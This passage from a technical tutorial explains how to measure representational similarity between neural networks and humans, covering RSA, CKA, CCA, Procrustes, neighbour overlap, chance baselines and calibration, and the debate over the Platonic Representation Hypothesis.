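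The last layer is also the one most specialised for the training task. In a classifier, it only has to keep the labels apart, and in a language model, it has to predict the next word rather than represent the current one. An earlier layer may therefore match human categories better. *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (Ding, Denain and Steinhardt, 2021) reports results from simple classifiers, called probes, trained on the layers of BERT, a 2018 language model. The probes' accuracy depended strongly on the layer and only weakly on the network's random starting values.

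It is safest to report the score at every layer. Researchers who need one number can choose the layer using one set of items and compute the score on another. Picking the best layer after seeing the scores favours models with many layers, as Khaous and Wisniewski found with speech models. Using a fixed relative depth, such as halfway through each model, avoids that problem but may miss the most relevant layer.

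### Choosing a token or an average

Most current language models divide text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and compute a vector for each token at each layer. A comparison usually needs one vector per item.

One option is to use the vector of a token that summarises the input. BERT has a special token at the start of the text for this purpose. In a model that reads from left to right, only the last token's vector can draw on the whole input, so researchers use that one. But the model also uses that vector to predict the next token, and the vector may change if the sentence ends with a full stop.

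Mean pooling instead averages the vectors of all the tokens. The average depends less on any one token, but for "a photograph of a penguin", most of it comes from words other than "penguin". If the items are single concepts, it is better to average only the tokens that spell the concept's name. Klabunde and colleagues ran their language tests with both the summarising token and the mean of all tokens.

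The same choice arises with image models. Some have a summarising token, and others average over positions in the picture, which discards information about where things are. CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions, also projects the picture's vector into a space shared with text. Sanders and colleagues used the projected vector. CLIP compares this vector with captions, so it is a reasonable choice for questions about meaning but a less obvious one for questions about appearance.

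### Choosing a prompt

The word "bat" on its own could mean an animal or a piece of sports equipment. A sentence such as "The bat is an animal" settles the meaning but also names the category. If the sentence for every animal contains the word "animal", the vectors for animals may cluster because of that word rather than the model's knowledge. Using the same neutral sentence for every item is better, and averaging over several such sentences reduces the effect of any one wording.

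Researchers can also prompt the model for similarity ratings instead of comparing its vectors. This gives the model the same task as the human participants and works with commercial models whose activations are not public. However, the ratings measure the model's behaviour and may not reflect the distances between vectors in any layer.

Sanders and colleagues asked vision-language models, which accept both pictures and text, to rate all 64,620 pairs of rock photographs for similarity from 1 to 9. GPT-4o gave more low ratings than people did. A second prompt told it to use the full scale and to prefer 4 or 5 when unsure, which spread out its ratings but still didn't match the human distribution. The ratings from the two prompts correlated at 0.923, and the maps of the rocks built from them were almost identical because the mapping method used only the rank order of the ratings. This suggests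 that the way a model uses the scale has little effect on the maps, but it is weaker evidence about prompts in general, since both prompts asked for the same kind of judgement.

### Centring, and a problem with cosine distance

Centring means subtracting each unit's average over all the items, so every unit has a mean of zero. This doesn't change straight-line (Euclidean) distances, because it shifts every item by the same amount. But it can greatly change cosine similarity, which depends on the angle between two vectors measured from the origin. Cosine distance is one minus the cosine similarity.

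Language models often have a few units with far larger activations than the rest. Suppose a model has three units. The first is always at 100, the second is 3 for animals and −3 for vehicles, and the third is 1 for things that are large for their category and −1 for small ones. A dog is (100, 3, 1), a cat (100, 3, −1) and a car (100, −3, −1). The cosine similarity is 0.9998 for dog and cat and 0.998 for dog and car, so both pairs look nearly identical. If we add a truck at (100, −3, 1), the averages over the four items are (100, 0, 0). Centring subtracts these averages from each item, which changes the similarity to 0.8 for dog and cat and −1 for dog and car.

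In this case the order of the pairs was right even before centring. The problem is worse if the large unit varies. Suppose it is 120 for the dog and car and 80 for the cat and truck, for some reason unrelated to their meaning. Centring reduces these values to 20 and −20, but this one unit still determines the result. The cosine similarity is 0.95 for dog and car but −0.96 for dog and cat.

Dividing each unit by its standard deviation would give all units equal weight, so the large unit would no longer dominate. It would also amplify units that carry little except noise and discard differences in scale that may be meaningful. The choice depends on whether the large unit carries information about the items. A simple check is to compute the score with and without the few largest units.

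Klabunde and colleagues found that a small difference in how vectors are prepared can affect how well a similarity measure performs. Two of their measures differed only in whether they scaled each model's whole set of vectors to the same overall size. On a test of whether a measure could distinguish BERT models trained on correct labels from those trained on randomised labels, the version with scaling scored 0.49 and the version without it scored 0.86, where 1 is perfect.

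### Representational similarity analysis

Because RSA is a correlation between two systems' lists of pairwise distances, its score runs from −1 to 1.

The name covers several calculations. *Geometry-aware similarity metrics for neural representations on Riemannian and statistical manifolds* (2026) uses Pearson's correlation, which measures how closely the two lists follow a straight line. Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, describe RSA as comparing the rank order of the distances, which is what Spearman's correlation does. Spearman's is often the better choice with human ratings, because a rating of 8 need not mean twice the dissimilarity of a 4. If there are no ties, it is

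ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / [N(N² − 1)]

where N is the number of pairs and d is the difference between a pair's two ranks. Here is an invented example with four items and therefore six pairs.

| Pair | Human dissimilarity | Human rank | Model distance | Model rank | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog–cat | 2 | 1 | 0.10 | 1 | 0 |
| dog–car | 8 | 4 | 0.60 | 3 | 1 |
| dog–truck | 9 | 5 | 0.80 | 5 | 0 |
| cat–car | 7 | 3 | 0.70 | 4 | −1 |
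| cat–truck | 10 | 6 | 0.90 | 6 | 0 |
| car–truck | 3 | 2 | 0.30 | 2 | 0 |

The squared differences add up to 2, so ρ = 1 − 12/210 = 0.943. The model's ranking differs from the people's only in whether the dog or the cat is more like a car.

Suppose a much cruder model distinguishes only animals from vehicles. It has one distance for the two pairs within a category and a larger one for the four pairs across categories. Tied pairs share their average rank, which is 1.5 for the first two and 4.5 for the other four. With ties, Spearman's correlation is the Pearson correlation of the ranks, here 12/√(17.5 × 12) = 0.83. Pearson's correlation on the original figures differs even less between the two models, at 0.974 for the detailed one and 0.947 for the crude one.

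A coarse split can therefore account for most of a high score. A model that got the split right but reversed the order of the within-category pairs, and likewise of the cross-category pairs, could still score 0.37. Adding more items doesn't solve the problem. With ten animals and ten vehicles, the crude model scores 0.86 if people rate every animal–vehicle pair as more different than any pair within a category.

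To fix this, researchers can also compute the score within each category. Ten animals form 45 pairs, and the crude model gives them all the same distance, so there is no variation to correlate and the model gets no score. The four items above are too few for this test because they include only one pair of animals. Researchers can also score the pairs across categories separately. The detailed model scores 0.80 on the four cross-category pairs above, while the crude model again gets no score because its distances don't vary.

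### Centred kernel alignment

In the remaining formulas, X is the table of one system's vectors, with a row for each item and a column for each unit, and Y is the other system's table. Both tables are centred. They must have the same items but can have different numbers of units.

The matrix XXᵀ contains the inner product (another name for the dot product) of every pair of items. CKA compares XXᵀ with YYᵀ by treating each as one long list of numbers and taking the cosine of the angle between them. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, who introduced the measure to the study of neural networks, show that this is equal to

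CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖ ‖ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all the squared entries. The score runs from 0, when no unit of one system has any linear relation to a unit of the other, to 1, when the two arrangements are the same apart from rotation and overall size.

This is linear CKA. Another version replaces the inner product with a function that falls off quickly with distance, so it gives more weight to near neighbours. Kornblith and colleagues got similar results from both versions in most of their experiments.

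### Canonical correlation

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) finds the weighted combination of X's units and the weighted combination of Y's units that correlate most strongly over the items. It then finds the next most correlated pair of combinations that is uncorrelated with the first pair, and so on. This gives a series of correlations ρ₁, ρ₂, … between 0 and 1. The usual summary is their average or the average of their squares.

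CCA gives equal weight to combinations that barely vary and combinations that vary a lot, which makes it sensitive to noise. Singular vector CCA (SVCCA) therefore first reduces each system to its top principal components (the directions along which the items vary most), keeping just enough to account for a fixed share of the variance, often 99%, and then applies CCA to those. Projection-weighted CCA keeps all the combinations but gives more weight to those that account for more of one system's activations.

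### Orthogonal Procrustes

Procrustes analysis tries to lay one arrangement on top of the other. It may rotate or reflect the whole arrangement but may not stretch or bend it. The distance is whatever mismatch remains:

d = min ‖X − YR‖

where R can be any rotation or reflection. *Geometric Stability* (2026) gives the standard way to find the best R. A singular value decomposition, a routine matrix calculation, writes YᵀX as UΣVᵀ, and the best R is UVᵀ. If one system has fewer units, Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024), in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*, suggest filling its table with columns of zeros until the widths match.

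Researchers usually first scale X and Y to a norm of 1 each. The squared distance d² then runs from 0 to 2, and 1 − d²/2 is a similarity from 0 to 1. Published versions differ. Sanders and colleagues, for example, also let the procedure stretch each dimension separately, which makes a good match easier to achieve.

### Mutual nearest neighbours

This measure ignores large distances. For each item, researchers list the k closest items in each system, count how many appear on both lists, and divide by k. The score is the average over all items and ranges from 0 to 1. If five of a robin's ten nearest neighbours in a model are also among its ten nearest neighbours according to people, the robin contributes 0.5.

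Klabunde and colleagues tested a closely related measure, Jaccard similarity, which divides the number of shared items by the number of distinct items across the two lists. The robin would contribute 5/15, or 0.33. Both scores depend on k. A small k tests fine distinctions, such as which birds are most like a robin, while a k as large as a whole category mostly tests whether members of the same category stay together.

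### Fitted maps

A fitted map asks how well one system can predict the other. Linear regression predicts each unit of X as a weighted sum of the units of Y, and the score is the share of X's variance that the best weights account for:

R² = 1 − min ‖X − YB‖² / ‖X‖²

where B holds the weights. The score depends on the direction. A detailed representation can predict a coarse one well, while the coarse one predicts the detailed one badly.

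With enough units, regression can fit almost any data, so researchers fit the weights on some items and test them on others. *Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts* (Kondapaneni, Mac Aodha and Perona, 2025) describes how Brain-Score, a benchmark that compares networks with animal brains, fits a weighted sum of a model's units to each recorded brain site, predicts the site's responses to new images, and correlates the predictions with the recordings. That correlation runs from −1 to 1. R² on new items can fall below zero, when the predictions are worse than guessing the average.

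### What each measure ignores

The table below shows which changes to a representation leave each score unchanged. The entries for CKA, canonical correlation and regression follow Kornblith and colleagues.

| Measure | Range | Rotation or reflection | Same rescaling of all units | Any invertible linear map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSA with Euclidean distance | −1 to 1 | ignored | ignored | changes the score |
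| Linear CKA | 0 to 1 | ignored | ignored | changes the score |
| CCA | 0 to 1 | ignored | ignored | ignored |
| SVCCA | 0 to 1 | ignored | ignored | ignored only if it keeps the same components |
| Orthogonal Procrustes, squared distance | 0 to 2 after scaling | ignored | ignored after scaling | changes the score |
| Mutual nearest neighbours | 0 to 1 | ignored | ignored | changes the score |
| Linear regression of X on Y | 0 to 1 on the items used for fitting | ignored | ignored | ignored for Y only |

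An invertible linear map reweights and mixes the units in a way that another linear map could undo. It can be a rotation, but it can also stretch one direction a thousandfold and shrink another. Adding the same vector to every item's representation also leaves all the measures unchanged, provided researchers centre the data or use Euclidean distances. With RSA that uses cosine distance on uncentred data, such a shift can change the score.

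### Why ignoring every linear map is too permissive

According to Kornblith and colleagues, earlier researchers argued, reasonably, that a similarity measure should ignore all invertible linear maps. The next layer of a network multiplies the activations by its own weights. If someone applied such a map to a layer's activations and its inverse to the next layer's weights, the network's output would stay exactly the same.

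Kornblith and colleagues object that a measure this permissive can fail to distinguish between layers. They prove that a measure that ignores all invertible linear maps gives the same score to every layer with at least as many units as there are items, as long as no item's vector is a weighted sum of the others. This happens because a linear map can then move the items anywhere. With one picture of each of the 1,854 THINGS objects, for example, CCA would find a perfect match between almost any two layers of 4,096 units, including untrained ones.

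Their other objection, which applies even with plenty of items, is that a measure that ignores all linear maps discards useful information about scale. Networks learn fastest along the directions in which their inputs vary most, so the scale of a direction affects what they learn. Networks that start from different random values also tend to develop similar large components.

In an invented example, models P and Q each have one unit for kind (animal or vehicle) and one for size.

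| | P: kind | P: size | Q: kind | Q: size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 10 | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| cat | 10 | −1 | 1 | −10 |
| car | −10 | −1 | −1 | −10 |
| truck | −10 | 1 | −1 | 10 |

In P, the dog is 2 away from the cat and 20 from the truck. In Q, it is 20 away from the cat and 2 from the truck. P groups the items by kind and Q by size, yet dividing P's first unit by 10 and multiplying its second by 10 produces Q. The measures give these scores:

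| Measure | Score for P and Q |
|---|---|
| CCA | 1.00 |
| Linear regression, in either direction | 1.00 |
| RSA with Spearman's correlation | 0.50 |
| Orthogonal Procrustes similarity | 0.20 |
| Linear CKA | 0.02 |
| SVCCA, keeping 99% of the variance | 0 |
| Nearest neighbour in common (k = 1) | 0 |
| RSA with Pearson's correlation | −0.49 |

CCA and regression score the models as identical because both models encode the same two facts about each item, its kind and its size. CKA is low because it weights each direction by its variance, and the two models' main directions are unrelated. SVCCA drops from 1 to 0 because kind accounts for 99.01% of the variance in P, so the 99% rule discards size in P and, likewise, kind in Q. A slightly higher threshold would keep both facts in both models and return the score to 1.

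The two versions of RSA even give scores with opposite signs, positive with Spearman's correlation and negative with Pearson's. In both models, the dog–car and cat–truck pairs are the farthest apart, at 20.1, because they differ in both kind and size. Spearman's correlation uses only ranks, so it counts this agreement fully even though 20.1 is hardly more than 20. Pearson's correlation mostly reflects the large gap between 2 and 20, and the pairs that are 2 apart in one model are 20 apart in the other.

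Kornblith and colleagues tested the measures on ten image networks that had the same design but different random starting values. For each layer of one network, they checked whether the most similar layer of another network was the corresponding one. Linear CKA identified the corresponding layer 99.3% of the time, linear regression 45.4%, SVCCA at most 15.1% and ordinary CCA at most 10.6%. This gap didn't carry over to Transformers, the type of network behind most current language models. All the measures did reasonably well on them, and one version of CCA was slightly ahead of linear CKA.

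### Testing the measures against behaviour

The layer-matching test assumes that corresponding layers should be the most similar. In 2021, Ding and colleagues sought a better-justified test, arguing that a good similarity measure should respond to changes that affect what a network can do (sensitivity) and ignore changes that don't (specificity).

Projection-weighted CCA failed a specificity test on pairs of BERT models that differed only in their random starting values. By this measure, the seventh layers of the two models were farther apart than the seventh layer was from any other layer of its own model.

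CKA failed the sensitivity test. Ding and colleagues deleted the principal components of BERT's last layer, smallest first, until each measure showed a larger change than it did between two differently initialised models. They also tracked how well a probe could tell positive film reviews from negative ones. The probe was 80% accurate before any deletions, compared with 50% for guessing.

| Measure | Share of components deleted before the measure registered it | Probe accuracy by then |
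|---|---|---|
| Projection-weighted CCA | about 55% | 75% |
| Orthogonal Procrustes | about 85% | 70% |
| Linear CKA | 97% | 63% |

The components with the most variance dominate CKA, so it changes little when only the other components change. This matters a good deal when comparing versions of a model.

Ding and colleagues then replaced these pass-or-fail tests with correlations. For many representations, they checked whether a larger distance from the best-performing one went with a larger difference in performance. Procrustes was the most consistent, with an average rank correlation of 0.580 on the language tests, compared with 0.557 for CKA and 0.544 for projection-weighted CCA. These averages are too close to give much basis for ranking the measures. No measure did well on the hardest tests, which used unusual or corrupted inputs. The correlations for a test of numerical reasoning ranged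 from 0.03 to 0.12.

The correlations also showed that some of the variation caused by random starting values was a real difference in behaviour, although Ding and colleagues had initially treated any response to those values as a fault in a similarity score. Across 100 copies of BERT fine-tuned with different random values, accuracy on one set of misleading sentences ranged from 0 to nearly 60%, and the distances between the copies' representations partly tracked these differences.

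### No measure wins everywhere

ReSi, the benchmark by Klabunde and colleagues, is much broader, covering 24 measures and 14 network designs for images, text and graphs (networks of linked items, such as papers that cite one another). Two of its six tests check whether representations differ more when models differ more in accuracy or in their individual predictions. Three more check whether a measure can separate groups of models trained differently: on partly random labels, on data with misleading shortcuts, or on data with different amounts of artificial variation. The last test checks whether neighbouring layers come out as more similar than distant ones.

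No measure did best in all three domains. CKA ranked first for language, eighth for vision and eleventh for graphs. Jaccard similarity, which few researchers had used for this purpose, did best overall for vision. Procrustes was always in the top half, while RSA and SVCCA did not stand out. Klabunde and colleagues recommend CKA or a related measure called distance correlation for language models, Jaccard similarity for vision models, and neighbour-based measures for graphs.

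These rankings are useful for comparing one network with another, but none of the six tests involves human judgements. A measure that detects random training labels well may not be good at detecting a human-like arrangement of birds. The tests also mainly cover the last layer of models trained to classify, and the largest language model had 1.7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. RSA's middling rank is therefore not a strong reason to avoid it when comparing models with people.

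### What a score implies about usable information

Suppose we assign a number to each item, such as its weight in kilograms, and two linear decoders, one for X and one for Y, try to recover these numbers from the activations. Harvey and colleagues prove that CKA and CCA both measure how well the two decoders' estimates agree, averaged over random assignments of numbers to items.

The two measures differ in what they charge the decoder for. For a target z and M items, the decoder's weights w maximise

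(1/M) zᵀXw − ½ wᵀGw

where G sets the cost. If G penalises large weights, the average agreement, after scaling, is CKA. If G penalises only the variance of the decoder's output, the result is the average squared correlation from CCA. In model P, size varies so little that a decoder needs large weights to recover it. CKA therefore counts size as nearly unavailable in P, while CCA counts it as fully available.

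Procrustes distance is stricter. If it is small, the decoders' estimates must also be close on average, but the estimates can be close without the distance being small if the difference between the two systems is spread over many dimensions. For a squared Procrustes distance of 1, the middle of its range, Harvey and colleagues' bounds put the average squared difference between the estimates at 0.5 to 1.5 if the systems effectively differ along two dimensions, but at only 0.02 to 0.06 if they differ along fifty.

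This gives the scores a concrete meaning, but the average is over random targets, most of which don't correspond to any property of interest. Readouts from two models could match on most of these targets but differ on the one property that matters, such as whether a mushroom is poisonous. Harvey and colleagues suggest that researchers could choose a set of relevant targets instead.

Almudévar and Ortega make the decoder's role explicit by defining two representations as similar if each can reconstruct the other using a specified family of maps. The score in one direction is the R² of the best map in the family, and the overall score is the lower of the two. Enlarging the family can never lower the score, so rotations with rescaling score at least as high as rotations alone, and unrestricted linear maps score at least as high as either. Models P and Q are therefore identical to an observer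 who can reweight the units but quite different to one who can't. Kornblith and colleagues' objection still applies, because a large enough family of maps will make almost any two representations similar.

They tested the account on 58 trained image networks and 12,459 pairs of layers. For the simplest type of network, their own score for rotations with rescaling accounted for 94% of the variation in CKA, 91% in RSA and 65% in SVCCA. CKA and RSA thus behave much like estimates of how well one representation can be rotated and rescaled to fit the other. The tests did not include Transformers or language models, so it isn't known whether the same is true of them.

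The same experiments support the lesson about coarse splits. Almudévar and Ortega used a small trained map to join the early layers of one network to the later layers of another, a technique called stitching, and measured how much accuracy the combined network kept. They tested the same representations on 100 fine categories and on the 20 broader groups containing them. The networks nearly always appeared at least as interchangeable on the broad groups as on the fine categories. A claim that two systems are similar should therefore state how fine the tested categories were.

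They also found that layers with very similar representations could nearly always replace each other, but many layers with dissimilar representations could too. Two networks can keep the same useful information but different irrelevant details.

### Matching the measure to the question

RSA is the natural choice when the human data consist only of judgements about pairs or triplets, because such data have no units to rotate or fit. It tests whether people and the model rank the pairs similarly, using the weights each gives to the items' properties.

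Those weights can hide agreement. Sanders and colleagues point out that people and a model might rely on the same dimensions, such as lightness and shininess, but weight them differently, which lowers the correlation between whole matrices. A fitted map is better for testing whether the model contains the human dimensions at all. It requires human data as coordinates, such as the dimensions that SPoSE derives from triplet choices, and held-out items. A high score shows that the information is linearly available in the model, but not that the model's own distances resemble human ones.

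For comparisons between two networks, CKA and Procrustes both keep the scale of each direction and don't require a one-to-one match between the networks' units. CKA better summarises the main structure, while Procrustes is more sensitive to smaller changes. Neighbour-based measures suit questions about fine distinctions, such as whether a model confuses kinds of bird. CCA is hard to recommend unless there are many more items than units and scale is irrelevant.

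Disagreements between the measures are often informative. A high score on a fitted map with a low RSA score suggests that two systems represent the same properties but emphasise different ones, as P and Q do. An RSA score that is high overall but low within categories suggests that the systems share only the broad division between categories.

None of these scores shows which items or properties made it high or low. To find out, Kondapaneni and colleagues break one network's activations into visual concepts, each corresponding to a group of similar image patches. They then test how well the other network can predict each concept. In their illustration, two networks share a concept for the sky behind a blue jay, but only one has a clear concept for the bird's tail.

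## Deciding whether a score is high

To interpret a similarity score, researchers need its null baseline, which is the score that the same measure gives to two unrelated representations. Linear CKA, for example, ranges from 0 to 1, but two tables of random numbers can score 0.5, 0.8 or even 0.99, depending only on their size. A score of 0.62 between a vision model and a language model therefore does not necessarily show strong agreement.

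### What two unrelated representations score

Suppose two models with d units each process the same n items, and every activation is replaced with an independent random number (mean 0, variance 1). CKA is the cosine between the models' n × n tables of inner products between items. Each diagonal entry is an item's inner product with itself, which is about d. The other entries average 0, and their squares average d.

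For the numerator, we multiply matching entries of the two tables and add up the results. The n diagonal entries contribute about d² each. The other products are negative as often as positive and roughly cancel, which leaves nd². The denominator is the sum of a table's squared entries, which is about the same for both tables: nd² from the diagonal and n(n − 1)d from the rest. Therefore

CKA ≈ nd² / [nd² + n(n − 1)d] = d / (d + n − 1)

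Leaving out centring, as this shortcut does, barely changes the result. With 1,024 units and 1,025 items, two unrelated representations score about 0.5. With 4,096 units and the same number of items, they score about 0.8, and with only 48 items they score 0.99. The score is high because every item resembles itself in both tables, which is true of any two systems.

Real activations are not independent random numbers, and their baseline is usually lower. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, give the exact average of CKA over all random pairings of the items:

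√(P₁P₂) / (n − 1)

Here P₁ and P₂ are the effective dimensions of the two representations. A representation whose variance is spread equally over 100 directions has an effective dimension of 100, however many units it has. Two such representations would have a baseline of about 0.10 over 1,025 items, even with 4,096 units each.

Mutual nearest neighbours has a much lower baseline, k/(n − 1), because each of an item's k neighbours in one model has that chance of being among its k neighbours in the other. With k = 10 and 1,024 items, the baseline is about 0.01, whatever the number of units. RSA also avoids the problem, because it leaves out the diagonal of each matrix and its correlation subtracts the average of the remaining entries. In simulations in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026), the RSA score for unrelated representations stayed near zero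 at every width.

Width also inflates the score when two representations really do agree to some extent. Gröger and colleagues prove that if the true CKA is 0.25, the score on a fixed set of items approaches 1 as the number of units grows. A larger model can therefore look more similar to another system only because it has more units.

### Calibrating a score by shuffling

Gröger and colleagues propose a correction that works for any similarity measure and needs no formula for the baseline:

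1. Compute the score with the items correctly paired.
2. Shuffle the items of one model, so that its vector for "robin" may now be paired with the other model's vector for "mug", and compute the score again. Repeat this at least 200 times.
3. Put the real score and the shuffled scores in order and find the threshold that cuts off the top 5%. With 200 shuffles there are 201 scores, and the threshold is the 191st from the bottom.
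4. Subtract the threshold from the real score and divide by the distance from the threshold to 1. If the result is negative, set it to 0.

The last step is

calibrated score = max[(s − τ) / (1 − τ), 0]

where s is the real score and τ the threshold. If the raw score of 0.62 has a threshold of 0.50, the calibrated score is 0.12/0.50 = 0.24. If a wider pair of models has a raw score of 0.84 and a threshold of 0.80, its calibrated score is 0.04/0.20 = 0.20. The second pair looked much more similar before calibration and slightly less similar after it.

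Researchers can also calculate a p-value from the shuffled scores. They count the shuffled scores that are at least as high as the real one, add 1, and divide by the number of shuffles plus 1. The smallest possible p-value with 200 shuffles is therefore 1/201, or about 0.005.

Shuffling is valid only if the items are interchangeable. If a set contains five photographs of each of 200 objects, researchers should shuffle whole objects and keep each object's photographs together. For a stricter test, they can shuffle only within categories. If animals swap places only with other animals, and vehicles only with other vehicles, every shuffle preserves the coarse split between the two. This raises the threshold, so the score can exceed it only through agreement within categories.

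### Removing the bias from CKA directly

For CKA there is also an analytical correction, called debiased or unbiased CKA. It sets the diagonals of both tables of inner products, K and L, to zero, and then computes

H(K, L) = [Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ + (Σ Kᵢⱼ)(Σ Lᵢⱼ) / ((n − 1)(n − 2)) − 2 Σ rᵢsᵢ / (n − 2)] / [n(n − 3)]

where rᵢ and sᵢ are the sums of row i in the two tables. The first term measures the agreement between the tables, and the other two do the work of centring. The debiased score is H(K, L) / √(H(K, K) H(L, L)).

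The score averages exactly zero when items are paired at random, as Shi and colleagues show. Individual scores typically fall above or below zero by √(2/(n(n − 3))) for n items, which is about 0.001 with 1,024 items and 0.03 with 48.

In *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024) compared one random table of 1,024 items with others that had between 10 and 250,000 columns. Ordinary CKA rose with the number of columns, while debiased CKA stayed near zero. *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (2026) reports the same fault in representations from language models, where adding noise or shuffling the items raised the ordinary CKA score.

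Debiasing corrects for having few items, but a bias remains when researchers record only a sample of a system's units. *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* (Chun, Canatar and colleagues, 2025) shows this and proposes an estimator that corrects for limited samples of both items and units. The missing units matter most for brain recordings, since researchers can usually read every unit of a model's layer.

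In Gröger and colleagues' simulations, calibrated CKA and debiased CKA gave nearly the same results for a single pair of layers. Debiased CKA is simpler to compute, but it does not correct for the choice of layers.

### When the score is the best of many

Two models with 24 and 32 layers form 768 pairs of layers, and many researchers report only the highest score. If each pair of unrelated layers had an independent 5% chance of exceeding its threshold, at least one of ten pairs would exceed it 40% of the time, and at least one of 768 almost certainly would. Neighbouring layers resemble each other, so the highest score is inflated less than this suggests, but deeper models, which form more pairs, still have the advantage that Khaous and Wisniewski found in their speech comparison.

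Gröger and colleagues give an upper limit for the average maximum over M unrelated pairs:

μ + 3σ√(ln M)

where μ is the average score of one pair and σ describes how much such scores vary.

Researchers correct for picking the highest score by repeating that selection on shuffled data. They apply the same shuffle to every layer of one model, recompute all 768 scores, and keep the highest. They repeat this 200 times and set the threshold using those 200 maxima and the real one. Calibrating each pair of layers separately and then picking the best leaves the selection uncorrected. In simulations with 2 to 128 random layers per model, scores calibrated that way still rose with the number of layers.

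### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

These corrections changed the reading of the well-known Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Minyoung Huh, Brian Cheung, Tongzhou Wang and Phillip Isola proposed in 2024 and named after Plato's idea of a single reality behind appearances. The hypothesis is that as AI models become more capable, their representations converge on one shared model of the world, whether they learn from pictures or from text. The main evidence came from 1,024 Wikipedia pictures and their captions. The better a language model was, the more closely its arrangement of the captions matched a vision model's arrangement of the pictures.

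Gröger and colleagues repeated the analysis with 12 language models and 17 vision models, which form 204 pairs. For each pair they took the best score over all layers. They then correlated the scores, before and after calibration, with the language model's capability.

| Measure | Correlation with capability, raw scores | Correlation with capability, calibrated scores |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
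| Debiased CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes similarity (48 pairs only) | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours, k = 10 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours, k = 100 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

After calibration, all 204 pairs still scored significantly above chance, but the global measures had a weaker tendency to rise with capability. Gröger and colleagues conclude that models converge on which items are near which, but not on the distances between them. They call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis. As further support, they report that most pairs showed no agreement beyond chance on a version of CKA that responds only to very short distances.

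They present this as a refinement of the original hypothesis, because two models with the same overall arrangement would also have the same neighbours. They caution that similarity has no true scale to check against, so they can report a lack of evidence for global convergence but can't rule it out. They say the global trend "largely disappears", which is a little strong for a correlation of 0.45. The 204 pairs also reuse the same 12 language models, so they carry much less information about capability than 204 independent observations would.

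### The dispute over what converges

Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, doubt that even the neighbours converge. Comparing ten neighbours out of 1,024 items is a coarse test, because they make up the nearest 1%. In a small collection, a photograph of a car may have any other car as its neighbour in both models. In a collection of millions, the nearest neighbours in the vision model can be cars in the same pose, while those in the language model are captions about the same make of car. When Koepke and colleagues enlarged the collection to 15 million items and still compared ten neighbours, the overlap between one vision model and one language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. The overlap between models of the same kind was still 0.35 to 0.62.

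The score of 0.008 is roughly 12,000 times the chance level for so large a collection, but it isn't high, since fewer than one neighbour in a hundred is shared. When k grew with the collection so that it always covered the nearest 1%, the overlap stayed stable. Shi and colleagues therefore attribute at least part of the collapse to the change of scale, because with k fixed, the score depends on finer distinctions as the collection grows.

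Shi and colleagues also challenge the evidence against global convergence. The chance level of CKA differs from layer to layer, and when researchers calibrate the maximum score across layers, the layer with the highest chance level sets the threshold, even if the models agree most at a different layer. In a hypothetical example, a small model's best score is 0.40 and its highest chance level is 0.10, while a large model's are 0.50 and 0.35. Using those chance levels as thresholds gives calibrated scores of 0.33 for the small model and 0.23 for the large one, so the large model now scores lower. But if its 0.50 came from a layer with a chance level of only 0.10, calibrating that layer alone would have given 0.44.

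They found this effect in real models. Across three sizes of LLaMA-1, a family of language models, calibrating the maximum changed the correlation between CKA and size from 0.68 to −0.85. In another family, Pythia, the correlation hardly changed, going from 0.93 to 0.89. When the layers were fixed in advance, at mid depth or at the end, the calibrated trend kept its direction in all four families tested.

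This is a good reason to treat global convergence as an open question, but it isn't strong evidence for it, because three model sizes can't establish a trend and the direction depended on preprocessing. In one model family, leaving out a step that clips extreme activations changed the correlation from 0.70 to −1.00. Calibrating a maximum is therefore still the right way to avoid mistaking chance for agreement, but it is a poor basis for comparing models of different sizes.

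A third position is that scale matters less than the kind of agreement. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) links all the items into a single tree with the smallest possible total length and counts the links that two models share. This overlap also tends to grow with capability after calibration, but the trend flattens as the links are required to have similar lengths. The paper concludes that models converge on which items are related, across the whole set and not only among close neighbours. But every such tree contains the link from each item to its nearest neighbour, and Shi and colleagues found that these made up about 88% of the shared links. The tree therefore adds little evidence about the whole set.

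Huh and colleagues do not seem to have published a reply, although Koepke and colleagues thank Isola for discussing their disagreements. The closest thing to a defence is *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues, 2026), which tested 21 language models, including newer ones for which Koepke and colleagues had found that the trend levels off. With the short, noisy Wikipedia captions, neighbour overlap correlated with general knowledge at 0.46. With detailed captions written by people, the correlation was 0.66 both before and after calibration, and 0.59 when those captions were cut to a tenth of their length. Overlap was not significantly related to the models' scores on a mathematics test.

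This work supports a modest version of the hypothesis. Vision and language models arrange what they represent in roughly the same way, and the match is often closer for language models with more knowledge. Nobody has shown that the models are converging on a single detailed representation.

### Other reference points

Even an untrained network can easily score above chance, because it preserves some of the structure of its input. Two pictures with similar pixels produce similar activations. Shuffling destroys this structure along with everything else, so a calibrated score can't separate what a model learned from what was already in the pictures. To separate them, researchers compare the trained model with the same architecture run with several sets of random weights.

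Comparisons with people have an upper reference point, the noise ceiling. For comparisons between two models, researchers can use the score of a pair that should agree well. Herbst and colleagues found neighbour overlaps above 0.3 between separately trained vision and language models on two sets of captions. These overlaps were about thirty times the chance level and higher than the overlap between the image and text halves of CLIP, which developers trained to match each other. Two models of the same kind reached about 0.5.

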